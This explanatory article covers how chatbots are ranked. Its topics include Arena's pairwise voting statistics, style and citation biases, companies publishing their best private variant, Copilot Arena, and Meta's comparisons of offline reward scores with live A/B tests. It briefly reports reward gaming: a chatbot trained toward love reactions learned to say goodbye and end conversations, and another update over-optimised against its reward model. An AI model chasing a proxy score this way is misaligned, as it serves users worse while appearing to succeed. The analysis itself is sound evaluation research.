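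The prediction can be wrong, because a single rating can't represent different strengths. Suppose X and Z do meet and each wins 50 of 100 votes, perhaps because Z is good at the things X is bad at. No set of ratings fits all three results. The best compromise puts X about 23 points above Y, and Y about 23 above Z. This implies that X should beat Y 53 per cent of the time and Z 57 per cent, but the actual figures were 60 and 50. Chiang and colleagues discuss this problem and offer a variant of the rating model that can represent results like these, as well as a way to calculate confidence intervals that remain valid when the formula is wrong. The intervals show how uncertain the compromise ratings are, but they don't make the ratings fit the results.

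Careless votes also affect the ratings. In the sample that the graduate students rechecked, GPT-4 Turbo beat the small Llama 2 model in 81 per cent of the original votes, but the two students picked it 87 and 89 per cent of the time. Under the formula, that is a lead of about 250 points from the public's votes and 330 to 370 from the students'. Votes cast at random pull every win rate towards 50 per cent, so they shrink the gaps between models without reversing the order.

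Arena did not start with this method. It first used the Elo system, which chess federations use to update a player's rating after every game:

$$\text{new rating}=\text{old rating}+K(S-p)$$

Here $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $p$ is the predicted chance of winning, and $K$ sets how far one game can move a rating. Elo gives recent games more weight, which makes sense for chess players because they improve or decline. But a given version of a language model usually stays the same, and LMSYS had the full record of battles, so it had less reason to favor recent votes. With Elo, the same votes in a different order would have produced different ratings. LMSYS first dealt with this by averaging over 1,000 random orders, and in December 2023 it switched to Bradley–Terry, which ignores the order of votes.

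The switch relies on the assumption that nothing changes over time, including the voters. After the switch, LMSYS noticed that OpenAI's March 2023 version of GPT-4 was rated 1201 and the June version 1152. The older version had left the site when the newer one arrived, so the two had faced different opponents and perhaps different voters. To find out whether people preferred the older version, LMSYS put it back and began collecting direct votes between the two. After 1,000 new votes, the older version was still doing well.

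### How many votes a small lead takes

A lead of 24 points gives a win probability of $1/(1+10^{-0.06})$, or 53.4 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that lead with a test at the 5 per cent level, the number of votes needed is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times0.25}{(p-0.5)^2}=\frac{1.96}{0.0345^2}\approx1{,}650$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of success. Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of votes needed.

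| Lead in points | Wins by the better model | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 100 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 |
| 24 | 53.4% | 1,650 |
| 12 | 51.7% | 6,600 |

These are direct votes with a clear winner, so the total would be higher with ties and "both are bad" votes included. But Bradley–Terry also uses each model's battles with other models, which reduces the number of direct votes needed. Either way, confirming a small lead took many votes. In early 2024 the whole site received 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day, spread over more than 50 models. A large search engine can collect that many interleaved searches almost at once.

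The models at the top are often much closer than 24 points. In the sample output of *Arena-Rank*, the software LMArena uses to calculate the ratings, OpenAI's o3 has 1,079.4 points and a version of ChatGPT-4o has 1,078.1, each with an interval of about 7 points either way. Even if both ratings were exactly right, o3 would win only 50.2 per cent of the time, and confirming its lead would take about 600,000 direct votes between the two. A difference that small is not a useful reason to choose one model over the other.

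### Steady choices and rising standards

The "both are bad" button lets researchers check whether arenas share the main strength of interleaving. A vote for one answer is a relative judgment, while "both are bad" is an absolute one because it depends on what the voter considers good enough. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed.

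Voters became harder to please, but they didn't change their minds about which model was better. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in each of 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall. When voters chose a winner, the stronger model's share of the wins showed no trend in 2024.

The rise also appeared among votes from the same network address, at 1.90 points a month, so more demanding visitors arriving can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues also found it in easy English prompts and in each of the seven most common languages. Their data included a difficulty label for each prompt but not the prompt itself, so they can't completely rule out that people were asking harder questions. Their explanation is that better models raised everyone's expectations.

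Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims found a similar pattern with search results, where absolute measures failed and relative ones worked. This matters for companies that collect ratings, because an assistant that gets fewer thumbs up this year than last could be just as good as before. Comparing it with another model in the same week, in an arena or an A/B test, avoids the problem.

### Did arenas come from interleaving?

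Arenas look so much like interleaving that one might assume the first grew out of the second. However, the people who built Chatbot Arena name other sources. Zheng and colleagues took the rating system from chess and noted that Anthropic had already used it for language models. Chiang and colleagues cite the 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, who were statisticians working on paired comparisons in experiments. Arena's *FAQ* still explains the ratings by reference to chess, and the examples that come with Arena-Rank include professional basketball and tournaments of the video game *Super Smash Bros.*

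Arena's voting is closer to side-by-side judging, in which people choose between two complete outputs. Anthropic collected such choices to train its models. Its dataset, which Chiang and colleagues list beside their own, has 338,704 conversations from only 143 people. Researchers had long compared pages of search results this way, as in the 2006 experiment on Google's rankings. Arena then opened the judging to anyone, with any prompt.

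One indirect link with interleaving is a problem called duelling bandits. In the ordinary bandit problem, a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines without wasting too much money on the others. In the duelling version, the gambler plays two machines at a time and learns only which did better. Yue and Joachims (2009) had search engines in mind when they wrote *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*. The machines are ranking systems, and each duel is one interleaved search. The engine has to learn which ranking is best while still giving its users good results.

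If the best system would beat the two systems in a duel with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, one common way to count the cost of that duel is

$$\left(p_1-\tfrac12\right)+\left(p_2-\tfrac12\right)$$

If the best system would win 60 per cent of searches against one of the two systems being compared and 55 per cent against the other, the regret is 0.15. It is zero only when the best system is compared with itself. A good strategy therefore shows people results from weak systems just often enough to establish that those systems are weak.

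Chiang and colleagues cite one duelling-bandits paper in a short survey of ranking methods, along with a general work on how search engines learn to rank, but no studies of interleaving. Unlike duelling bandits, their rule for pairing models aims to reduce uncertainty about the ratings, without trying to spare visitors bad answers. A reference list can't show everything they had read, but nothing in the record supports the idea that they took their method directly from search evaluation. More likely, both fields arrived at the same solution because they had the same problem, that people are better at choosing than at grading.

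The similarity is still useful because it shows which interleaving findings might carry over. In both methods, real users see output from two systems at once and choose between them without knowing which system is which. These features made interleaving sensitive.

But the people in an interleaving experiment are trying to get something done, and don't know that results are being compared. Chiang and colleagues expected most visitors to their chat arena to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. Someone who asks an arena how to fix a dripping tap may not have one, in which case she has no reason to care whether the instructions work and can't test them before she votes. Her vote is a stated opinion about two texts, so it can reflect biases or a deliberate attempt to game the ranking. Voting also takes more effort than clicking, since she has to read both answers.

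### Two completions in a working editor

Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *Copilot Arena*, an extension for a popular code editor. It recovers much of what chat arenas lose. As a programmer types, the extension shows two suggestions for the next piece of code, one above the other, from two unnamed models. The programmer can press Tab to insert the top one, press Shift+Tab to insert the bottom one, or ignore both and keep typing. Inserting a suggestion counts as a vote for the model that wrote it, and Chi and colleagues fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes.

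| | Interleaving | Chat arena | Copilot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people see | One merged list | Two whole answers | Two code suggestions |
| What counts as a vote | A click | Pressing a button | Inserting the code |
| Why people are there | To find something | Often to compare models | To write a program |
| Do they know about the comparison? | No | Yes | Yes |
| If both are bad | They may click nothing | They can say so | They keep typing |

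A programmer who inserts bad code has to fix it, so they have a reason to choose well. Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The extension showed more than 4.5 million suggestions in that time, or about 390 for every vote.

People also chose the top suggestion 86 per cent of the time. Chi and colleagues suspected that they were pressing Tab out of habit, but they typically took six seconds to choose the top suggestion, which is long enough to read it, and nine to choose the bottom one. People may have read the top suggestion, found it good enough and stopped, as searchers do with the first result.

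The extension puts the two suggestions in random order, so the habit favours no model on average, but it still increases the number of votes needed to tell models apart. Suppose one model would win 60 per cent of the time if position made no difference, and being on top multiplies a model's odds of winning by six. It would then win 90 per cent of the time on top and 20 per cent at the bottom, an average of 55 per cent. Its margin over an even split is halved, so by the earlier formula it takes about four times as many votes to detect.

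Chi and colleagues compared their ranking of the models with rankings from other sources:

| Compared with Copilot Arena | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, coding prompts only | 0.62 |
| Chatbot Arena, all prompts | 0.48 |
| Three static coding benchmarks | −0.15 to 0.10 |

Benchmark scores were almost no help in predicting which models programmers would choose. Chi and colleagues conclude that human feedback captures something that static benchmarks miss. That may be true, but with at most ten models, chance would produce a correlation as strong as the 0.62 between chat votes and programmers' choices more than 5 times in 100. The comparison therefore can't establish that chat votes predict those choices, or that they do so better than benchmarks.

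The tasks differ enough to explain much of the disagreement. Most of Copilot Arena's suggestions had to fit into a gap in existing code, while only 2.6 per cent of the coding prompts in Chatbot Arena asked for this. The type of program also mattered, more than the programming language did. When Chi and colleagues compared votes on websites and their servers with votes on algorithms, which are closer to what benchmarks test, 28 of 90 head-to-head win rates differed by more than 16.6 percentage points. Only six differed that much when the programming language changed.

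Even here, programmers may regret their votes, because inserted code can turn out to be wrong a minute later. In METR's trial with experienced developers, most said they made major changes to the AI's code. Chi and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the inserted code survives. The extension waits until both suggestions are ready before showing either, which keeps a fast model from winning just by appearing first. But programmers were less likely to accept either suggestion when they had to wait longer, so a model could top this ranking and still be too slow for people to want to use.

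## What arena votes measure

An arena's rating formula works the same way whether voters favor accurate answers or long ones, so the meaning of a high rating depends on who votes, what they ask, and why they choose one answer over another.

### The voters and their prompts

In Chatbot Arena's first three months, about 53,000 votes came from about 19,000 network addresses, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023). The site's text leaderboard had 9.19 million votes by 18 November and about 50,000 more four days later (Arena, 2026). More votes make the ratings more precise, but they don't make the voters representative, because people choose whether to visit the site and whether to vote.

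Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed picture of these visitors in *Search Arena*. They added a tab to the site for assistants that search the web before answering. In seven weeks, 11,650 people from 136 countries had 24,069 conversations there and cast 12,652 votes, about one per person. English accounted for 58 per cent of the prompts, Russian for 12 per cent and Chinese for 7 per cent. Only 19 per cent of the prompts asked for a simple fact, which is all that some static benchmarks for these assistants test. The rest asked for things such as recommendations, explanations or analysis.

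On the main text leaderboard, people often ask for help with programming, problem-solving and creative writing. In November 2025 the site classed about a third of these prompts as hard and only 5.5 per cent as expert-level, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Many visitors also type the same stock prompts, and a filter for repeated prompts removes about 10 per cent of all votes.

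Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10 per cent of single-model chats into battles between two models. The people in these chats did not come to judge models, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder. Arena has counted their votes since May, after correcting for two biases, one towards the answer on the left and the other towards models from the company whose model the voter had already been talking to.

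People can also try to manipulate the ratings by voting for a model they recognise or by voting many times. The site filters out voters with unusual voting patterns.

Most votes seem to express a real preference. Three experts rejudged 100 Search Arena battles and, excluding ties, agreed with the original voter 68 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Miroyan and colleagues do not count the other 32 per cent as mistakes, since only the person who wrote the prompt knows what they wanted. This reasoning is more convincing for matters of taste, such as a restaurant recommendation, than for matters of fact, such as the date of an event.

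### Length and formatting

By 2024, users of the site had noticed that some small models ranked surprisingly high. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) investigated whether the way answers looked was responsible. It added a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma z)}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z$ is the difference in style between their answers, and $\gamma$ is how much that difference matters to voters. For length, $z$ is a rescaled version of

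$$\frac{\text{length}_A-\text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A+\text{length}_B}$$

Dividing the difference in length by the total length makes a 20-word gap count for little between answers of 520 and 500 words, but for a lot between answers of 40 and 20. A program then estimates the models' strengths and the style effects together from the votes. LMSYS also included the number of headings, lists and pieces of bold text.

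Length had by far the largest effect on votes, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If $z$ is in standard deviations, as is usual, a model would win 56 per cent of votes against an equally strong rival when its answer is one standard deviation longer. That advantage equals about 43 rating points, far more than the gaps between the leading models.

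Removing these effects changed the ranking, though not at the very top:

| Model, August 2024 | Rank from votes alone | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

The correction is useful, but a style-controlled rating can still misstate a model's quality. LMSYS warns that length and quality may go together. If a model shows its working on a maths problem, for example, its answer is longer and also more likely to be right, yet the formula attributes some of its wins to length. Any kind of style that the formula leaves out also still affects the ratings. Arena later added emoji counts and a measure of how positive or negative an answer sounds to the formula.

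The size of the effect also varies with the task. In Search Arena, the coefficient for length was 0.334 overall but only 0.156 for factual questions, where people presumably want just the fact. In August 2025 the site stopped applying style control to its search leaderboard by default, because style worked differently there. A style-controlled rating estimates how often people would prefer a model if its answers had the same style as its rival's. Someone choosing a chatbot may care more about the ordinary rating, which estimates how often people prefer the answers the model actually gives.

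### Citations that support nothing

Assistants that search the web usually cite the pages they used, and voters in Search Arena preferred answers with more citations. To test whether this preference depended on the quality of the citations, Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to split the answers from about 800 conversations into separate claims. Their program fetched the page cited for each claim and labelled it as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The researchers then added the number of citations of each kind to the rating formula, as LMSYS had done with length.

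Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so voters seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect in either direction.

This is a correlation, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. An answer with many citations may also cover more ground, and voters may have been rewarding that. For some of the irrelevant citations, the claim went only slightly beyond what the page said, so a voter would have had to read the page carefully to notice.

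Another of their experiments suggests that voters also respond to substance. They entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary text arena both with and without web search, and hid the citations. Over 544 battles the two versions did about equally well, but on factual questions voters significantly preferred the one that could search. With the citations hidden, its advantage must have come from the text. Miroyan and colleagues think voters preferred it because it gave more precise figures, dates and names. These details may have helped because they were right or because they looked authoritative.

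In search, an attractive title can draw undeserved clicks to a page. But the searcher discovers the page is poor as soon as she opens it, and engineers can see her return to the results and try another. An arena voter impressed by a row of citations can vote without opening any of them, and the vote data won't show whether any were worthless.

### Checking the claims directly

In July 2026 Arena introduced a ranking that takes accuracy into account. It had extracted more than 2 million checkable claims from answers in its text and search battles and used a system of AI search agents to estimate how likely each claim was to be true. In the text arena, an answer contained five such claims on average, and 87 per cent of claims were true, which works out at about two false claims for every three answers.

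Models' accuracy scores were only weakly related to their vote scores. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points when accuracy counted for more. Models from OpenAI and xAI tended to rise or stay level, while those from Anthropic and Google tended to fall or stay level. Two models, from Meta and Baidu, dropped sharply. Vote ratings had been rising at nearly every company, but only OpenAI's models had also become steadily more accurate.

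A weak relationship is partly expected, because the scoring does not penalise a model for making no claims. A model that refuses to answer can look perfectly accurate while voters rightly reject it. The checkers are also language models, with the weaknesses of any LLM judge. Even so, the result is direct evidence that votes and accuracy are largely unrelated in the same battles that produced the ratings.

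Arena argues that rewarding style is not a mistake in itself, because communicating well is part of a good answer. The danger is that style can hide errors, and measuring those errors addresses this more directly than subtracting points for length. The new ranking gives accuracy a weight of 25 per cent, but at launch readers had to switch the ranking on.

### The best of 27 tries

Companies can also raise their ratings by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examined about 2 million battles and 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the site. The paper found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of a model under false names and published only the score of the version they released. Meta had 27 such versions on the site in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and Google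 had 10.

To see why this matters, suppose a company tests several variants that are all equally good. Each score is the true rating plus some random error, because each variant faces a different sample of voters. The company picks the highest score, which probably belongs to the variant with the luckiest voters. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard error $s$, the winner's score is too high by an average of $c_n s$, where $c_n$ depends on the number of variants:

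| Variants tested | $c_n$ | Average error if $s$ is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 |

The best of 27 equally good variants will score about 2.0 standard errors too high. A text model with about 4,000 votes typically has a standard error of 5 points, so the best variant's score would be about 10 points too high. That is enough to move a model up several places near the top of the leaderboard, but not to turn a poor model into a leading one.

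Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site by entering the same small Cohere model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had an interval of roughly 20 points either way, so the 17-point gap could easily be due to chance. With a standard error of about 11 points, the best of 27 copies of this model would have scored about 22 points too high.

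### The operators' reply

Arena rejected much of this. It replied that the overlapping intervals showed that the two scores were consistent. That is true, but it does not answer the criticism, because a company still gains from being able to publish the higher of two consistent scores.

Arena's reply is stronger on the size of the gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* described a simulation in which testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points, though elsewhere it gives about 50 points for 20 variants. Arena pointed out that these figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ from one another, which Singh and colleagues had chosen. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which matches the last row of the table. It added that the error disappears as new votes come in, because the voters who happened to favor the selected variant become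 a smaller share of the total.

Arena also argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is a good thing. Real variants do differ, so this deserves a calculation. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of $\tau$. The highest-scoring of $n$ variants will then, on average, score above the typical variant by

$$c_n\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2},\qquad\text{of which a share }\ \frac{s^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\ \text{ is luck}$$

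With 27 variants, $\tau=10$ and $s=5$, the winner scores about 22 points above the typical variant. Luck accounts for 4 or 5 of those points, which will disappear as new votes come in. The other 18 reflect a real difference in how much voters like the variant. But if the variants differ mainly in length, warmth or formatting, the company has used the arena to find the style that voters like best. A rival that could test only one version could not do this, even if its model was just as capable.

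The two sides also disagreed about data. Companies receive the prompts that people send to their models, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2 per cent of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent. One model from each company appeared in up to 34 per cent of battles on its busiest day, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, appeared in more than 3.3 per cent. The site had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it listed only 47 as retired.

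Arena read *The Leaderboard Illusion* as saying that open models had 8.8 per cent of battles, and objected that they had 40.9 per cent. The paper gives 8.9 per cent for models whose makers publish everything and a separate 29.7 per cent for models whose makers publish only the trained model. Together these make 38.6 per cent, which is close to Arena's figure. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for.

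Access to arena data could matter a good deal. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on examples of which 70 per cent came from the arena, its win rate on a benchmark called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an LLM judge, so the experiment can't establish how people would vote. That objection is fair, but the experiment still shows that a model can learn to do well on arena-style prompts without improving much elsewhere.

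### What the site changed

Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company could test at once, for example to three. The site did neither. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated in April, allows every company to test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately, and withdraw a variant before testing ends. The site also still shares conversations with companies to help them improve the unreleased models they test, so a company that tests more variants still gets more data.

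Other changes reduce the problem. Since September 2025, the site has marked a model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive if the model was on the site anonymously before its release. The site had at first planned to do this only when a company tested more than ten models at once. It now also keeps a public list of retired models. A company cannot stop the testing of a public model once it begins, and the site will publish the score.

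A company that wants a score for a model just before its release must now confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, the site removes the score until it can test the public version. This rule addresses what happened with Llama 4.

### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. A version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental ranked second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta openly labelled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the model they could download. They then found that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had done well in the arena.

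The site's operators responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), they said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They added the public version to the site and promised to change their rules.

The public version has done much worse, ranking 260th of 427 models on 22 November 2026. Most of that fall is due to newer models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been one place above the experimental version, was still 95th. The site may have changed its method in ways that lowered one model's rank more than the other's, so the gap of 165 places is only a rough guide to how much the customisation helped.

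The rating fairly measured how much voters liked the experimental model, and nothing suggests that their votes were false. But the public could not use that model, and readers took the rating as a measurement of the one Meta released. If Meta had released the experimental version instead, the rating would have applied to the public model, but people might still have found its long, excited answers tiring after a week.

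### Gemini and Claude in November 2026

By late 2026 the top of Arena's text leaderboard looked quite different from benchmark rankings. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly column on a Chinese technology news site, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first for 16 to 22 November, with 1,527 points. Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1,503, level with Claude Opus 4.6, which had been on Arena since February. The leaderboard's own page for 22 November (Arena, 2026) instead has Opus 4.6 seventh with 1,503 and Fable 5.2 eighth with 1,502. That same month the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks.

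Gemini 4 Carbon's 24-point lead is probably real. Both models had only about 4,000 to 5,000 votes, and their intervals were 10 and 9 points either way, so the interval for the difference is roughly 11 to 37 points. But a 24-point lead means winning only 53.4 per cent of votes. The tie between Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.6 is less certain than it looks, because Fable 5.2 could be 9 points better or worse, and the models in seventh to tenth place were within 2 points of one another.

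One explanation is that votes miss capability. Suppose a new model wins 70 per cent of votes on expert-level prompts, a lead of 147 points, but its answers to everything else are no better or worse than its rival's. If expert prompts are 5.5 per cent of the total, its overall win rate is

$$0.055\times0.70+0.945\times0.50=0.511$$

This is worth about 8 rating points, less than the margin of error on Fable 5.2's score, so a large improvement on difficult work could barely show on the text leaderboard. The results on citations and accuracy suggest that voters may also fail to recognise a better answer. No OpenAI model was in the top 15, although OpenAI's models had tended to rise in July when accuracy counted for more.

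The site's other leaderboards support this explanation:

| Ranking | Place of Claude Fable 5.2 | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 7th or 8th | Votes on chat answers |
| Front-end development | 1st | Votes on web pages that models build |
| Agents | 1st | How people react and behave during longer tasks |
| Artificial Analysis index | 1st | Benchmark scores |

Fable 5.2 led the agent leaderboard with 27.4 per cent, against 19.1 for second place. Three of these four rankings use evidence from real users, so a difference between people and benchmarks doesn't fully explain the split. Fable 5.2 did best where the work was harder and where people could see whether the result worked. For example, people notice a web page that fails to load much more easily than a false date in a fluent paragraph.

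The other explanation is that indexes miss what people like. Much of what people ask a chatbot has no answer that a benchmark could check. Someone who wants help with a wedding speech may care about tone, length and whether the assistant understood the request. An older model that writes pleasantly can remain as good as a new one for this kind of request, and an index built from science questions and programming tasks would not show it. Benchmarks also failed to predict programmers' choices in Copilot Arena, which supports this explanation.

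The two explanations are compatible. Arena describes the text leaderboard as showing which model is best at "everyday chat", and the tie between Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.6 may be quite accurate for that use. The standings cannot show how much of Gemini 4 Carbon's lead comes from more helpful answers and how much from answers that merely look better. Separating the two would require ratings from the same people after they had acted on the advice.

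### What an arena rank supports

If one model leads another by more than the margin of error, visitors to the site will probably choose the higher-ranked model's answers more often, on the prompts they usually type and after reading each answer once. This is useful to a company that wants a pleasant general chatbot, if its customers resemble those visitors and it will use the exact version the site tested. The company should also compare the leaderboard with and without style control. If a model drops sharply under style control, much of its rank comes from length and formatting, which the company may be able to get from another model by asking for longer answers or more lists.

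An arena rank is a poor basis for choosing a model for work in which users cannot easily spot mistakes. A law firm, for example, would learn little from the overall text ranking. Arena found models' claims least accurate on legal and government questions, and people who need to ask a legal question generally cannot reliably tell a correct answer from a persuasive wrong one. The firm would do better to have lawyers check the models' answers to its own questions, and to use the arena only to choose which few models to test.

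## Whether offline scores predict live tests of model updates

An A/B test of a new assistant version takes days and gives some users a version that may be worse than the old one. Developers also produce far more candidates than they can test this way, so they score them offline and send only the most promising ones to users. This makes sense only if the offline scores predict the live results.

Three reports from Meta and one from Microsoft, published in 2025 and 2026, compare offline scores with live tests, and their results differ greatly. One of Meta's offline scores had a correlation of 0.95 with users' behaviour. For GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, none of five offline benchmarks had a statistically significant relationship with what programmers did.

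### Predicting love reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to add a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. They do this for about one answer in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model as a reward model to estimate how likely an answer was to get a heart. They trained it on a million answers, a tenth of which had received one.

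They chose hearts partly because people who gave them tended to come back. New users who marked a 10-percentage-point higher share of answers with a heart on their first day had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs up. People who already like the chatbot probably both give more hearts and return more often, so this does not show that an answer that earns a heart makes anyone return.

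To test the reward model, Han and colleagues had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts. Each version's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in love reactions in its A/B test. They concluded that Meta could use the score to block any version that would receive fewer love reactions, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

Ten versions is a small sample, but the 95 per cent confidence interval still runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. The task was fairly easy, though. The reward model had learned to predict the same reaction, on the same product, that the live tests counted, and none of the ten versions had been trained to earn hearts. Han and colleagues warn that slower outcomes, such as whether people keep using the chatbot, can be much harder to predict.

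### Training for hearts

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the model that differed only in how much weight the love score had when combined with scores for helpfulness and safety. At each step, the model wrote four answers to a prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the highest combined score.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the love score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
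| Average love score, offline | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Love reactions in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score, offline | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The love score still predicted love reactions. The score rose by 18 and 33 per cent in the two trained versions, and the version with the larger rise also had the larger increase in love reactions. Each version answered about a million prompts, so the baseline received roughly 1,000 love reactions and the aggressive version 1,280, a gain of about 28 per cent (interval 19 to 37 per cent).

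But hearts had become a worse sign of a good answer. People often leave a heart as they sign off, and in the training data, answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The aggressive version learned to end conversations, and it repeatedly said goodbye to one user who kept typing gibberish. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

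Over-optimisation of a learned proxy usually begins this way. When training picks the best of four answers by an imperfect score, some answers win because they are better and others because of errors in the score. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of steps, but a consistent one, such as scoring goodbyes too highly, builds up.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 per cent in the moderate version and 16 per cent in the aggressive one. However, the helpfulness score comes from another reward model and has no natural zero, so the percentages show little beyond the direction of the change. Developers who ran an A/B test that counted only hearts would have picked the aggressive version. A live test does not protect against over-optimisation if it counts the same thing that the developers trained the model to produce.

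### Engagement breadth and depth

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) used broader measures. They describe 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, chatbots with invented personalities that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight versions in seven-day A/B tests, usually with 10 per cent of traffic in each group.

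Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which people in the group used the characters. Engagement depth is the average amount of use over the week, counting only people who used them at all. If the amount of use is the number of messages sent, then for a group of $n$ people

$$\text{breadth}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{days active}_i}{7},\qquad \text{depth}=\frac{\text{messages sent by the whole group}}{\text{number of people who sent any}}$$

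Depth can be misleading unless it is read together with breadth. Suppose a group has ten people. Five are active on four days and send 20 messages each, and five are active on one day and send 2 each. Breadth is 36 per cent and depth is 11 messages. If a new version drives away the five light users and changes nothing for the others, breadth falls to 29 per cent but depth rises to 20 messages, although nobody has sent more. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but depth includes only the people who stayed.

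Before each release, the team also calculated an offline win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the new version's answer higher than the previous version's. The reward model had been trained on annotators' choices between pairs of answers. The team did this for conversations from real users and for internal ones, in which staff and contractors had talked to the model. In the table, an asterisk marks a live result whose interval excludes zero.

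| Version | Win rate, internal | Win rate, users | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49.7% | 52.2% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 59.4% | 53.6% | +1.7%* | +1.4% |
| 10 | 65.8% | 63.7% | +2.1%* | +3.8%* |
| 11 | 63.7% | 66.5% | +4.5%* | +18.2%* |
| 12 | 43.7% | 70.7% | +0.1% | −2.9%* |
| 13 | 57.3% | 58.8% | +2.1%* | +19.4%* |
| 14 | 57.3% | 68.1% | +8.8%* | +11.2%* |
| 15 | 50.3% | 55.7% | +0.4% | +5.0%* |

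Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth. Their figures show six, because breadth fell slightly with version 8, though by much less than the margin of error. Either way, most updates made people use the characters more, though that doesn't necessarily mean the updates were good for them.

### Version 12

The win rate was not a reliable guide to the success of version 12, which Meta released in November 2024. That version had the highest win rate of any on conversations from real users, at 70.7 per cent, but breadth hardly moved and depth fell by 2.9 per cent.

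Version 12's win rate of only 43.7 per cent on the internal conversations had been a warning, because it meant that the reward model usually scored the previous version's answers higher. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model too far towards whatever scored well on user conversations, so that it produced kinds of answers the reward model could not judge reliably. The live measure fell with version 12, whereas with Han and colleagues' aggressive version it had kept rising while the answers got worse.

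A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from, and one at Meta went out of date quickly. Nie and colleagues trained it on annotators' choices up to late September 2024. It picked the preferred answer 61 per cent of the time on choices made during live chats in the latest batch of that data. Its accuracy fell to 50 to 51 per cent, about chance, on three batches from the following three months. Another reward model, trained on data up to late December, was right 63 to 67 per cent of the time on all four batches.

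A different type of reward model, which read both answers together instead of scoring each separately, did not detect the problem either. It still gave version 12 a win rate of 66.8 per cent on user conversations. Nie and colleagues also mention version 12's heavy use of emoji, but by their figures emoji appeared in 16.7 per cent of its answers, compared with 15.9 per cent for version 11. That measure counts an answer with one emoji the same as an answer with ten, so it may have hidden an increase in the number of emoji per answer.

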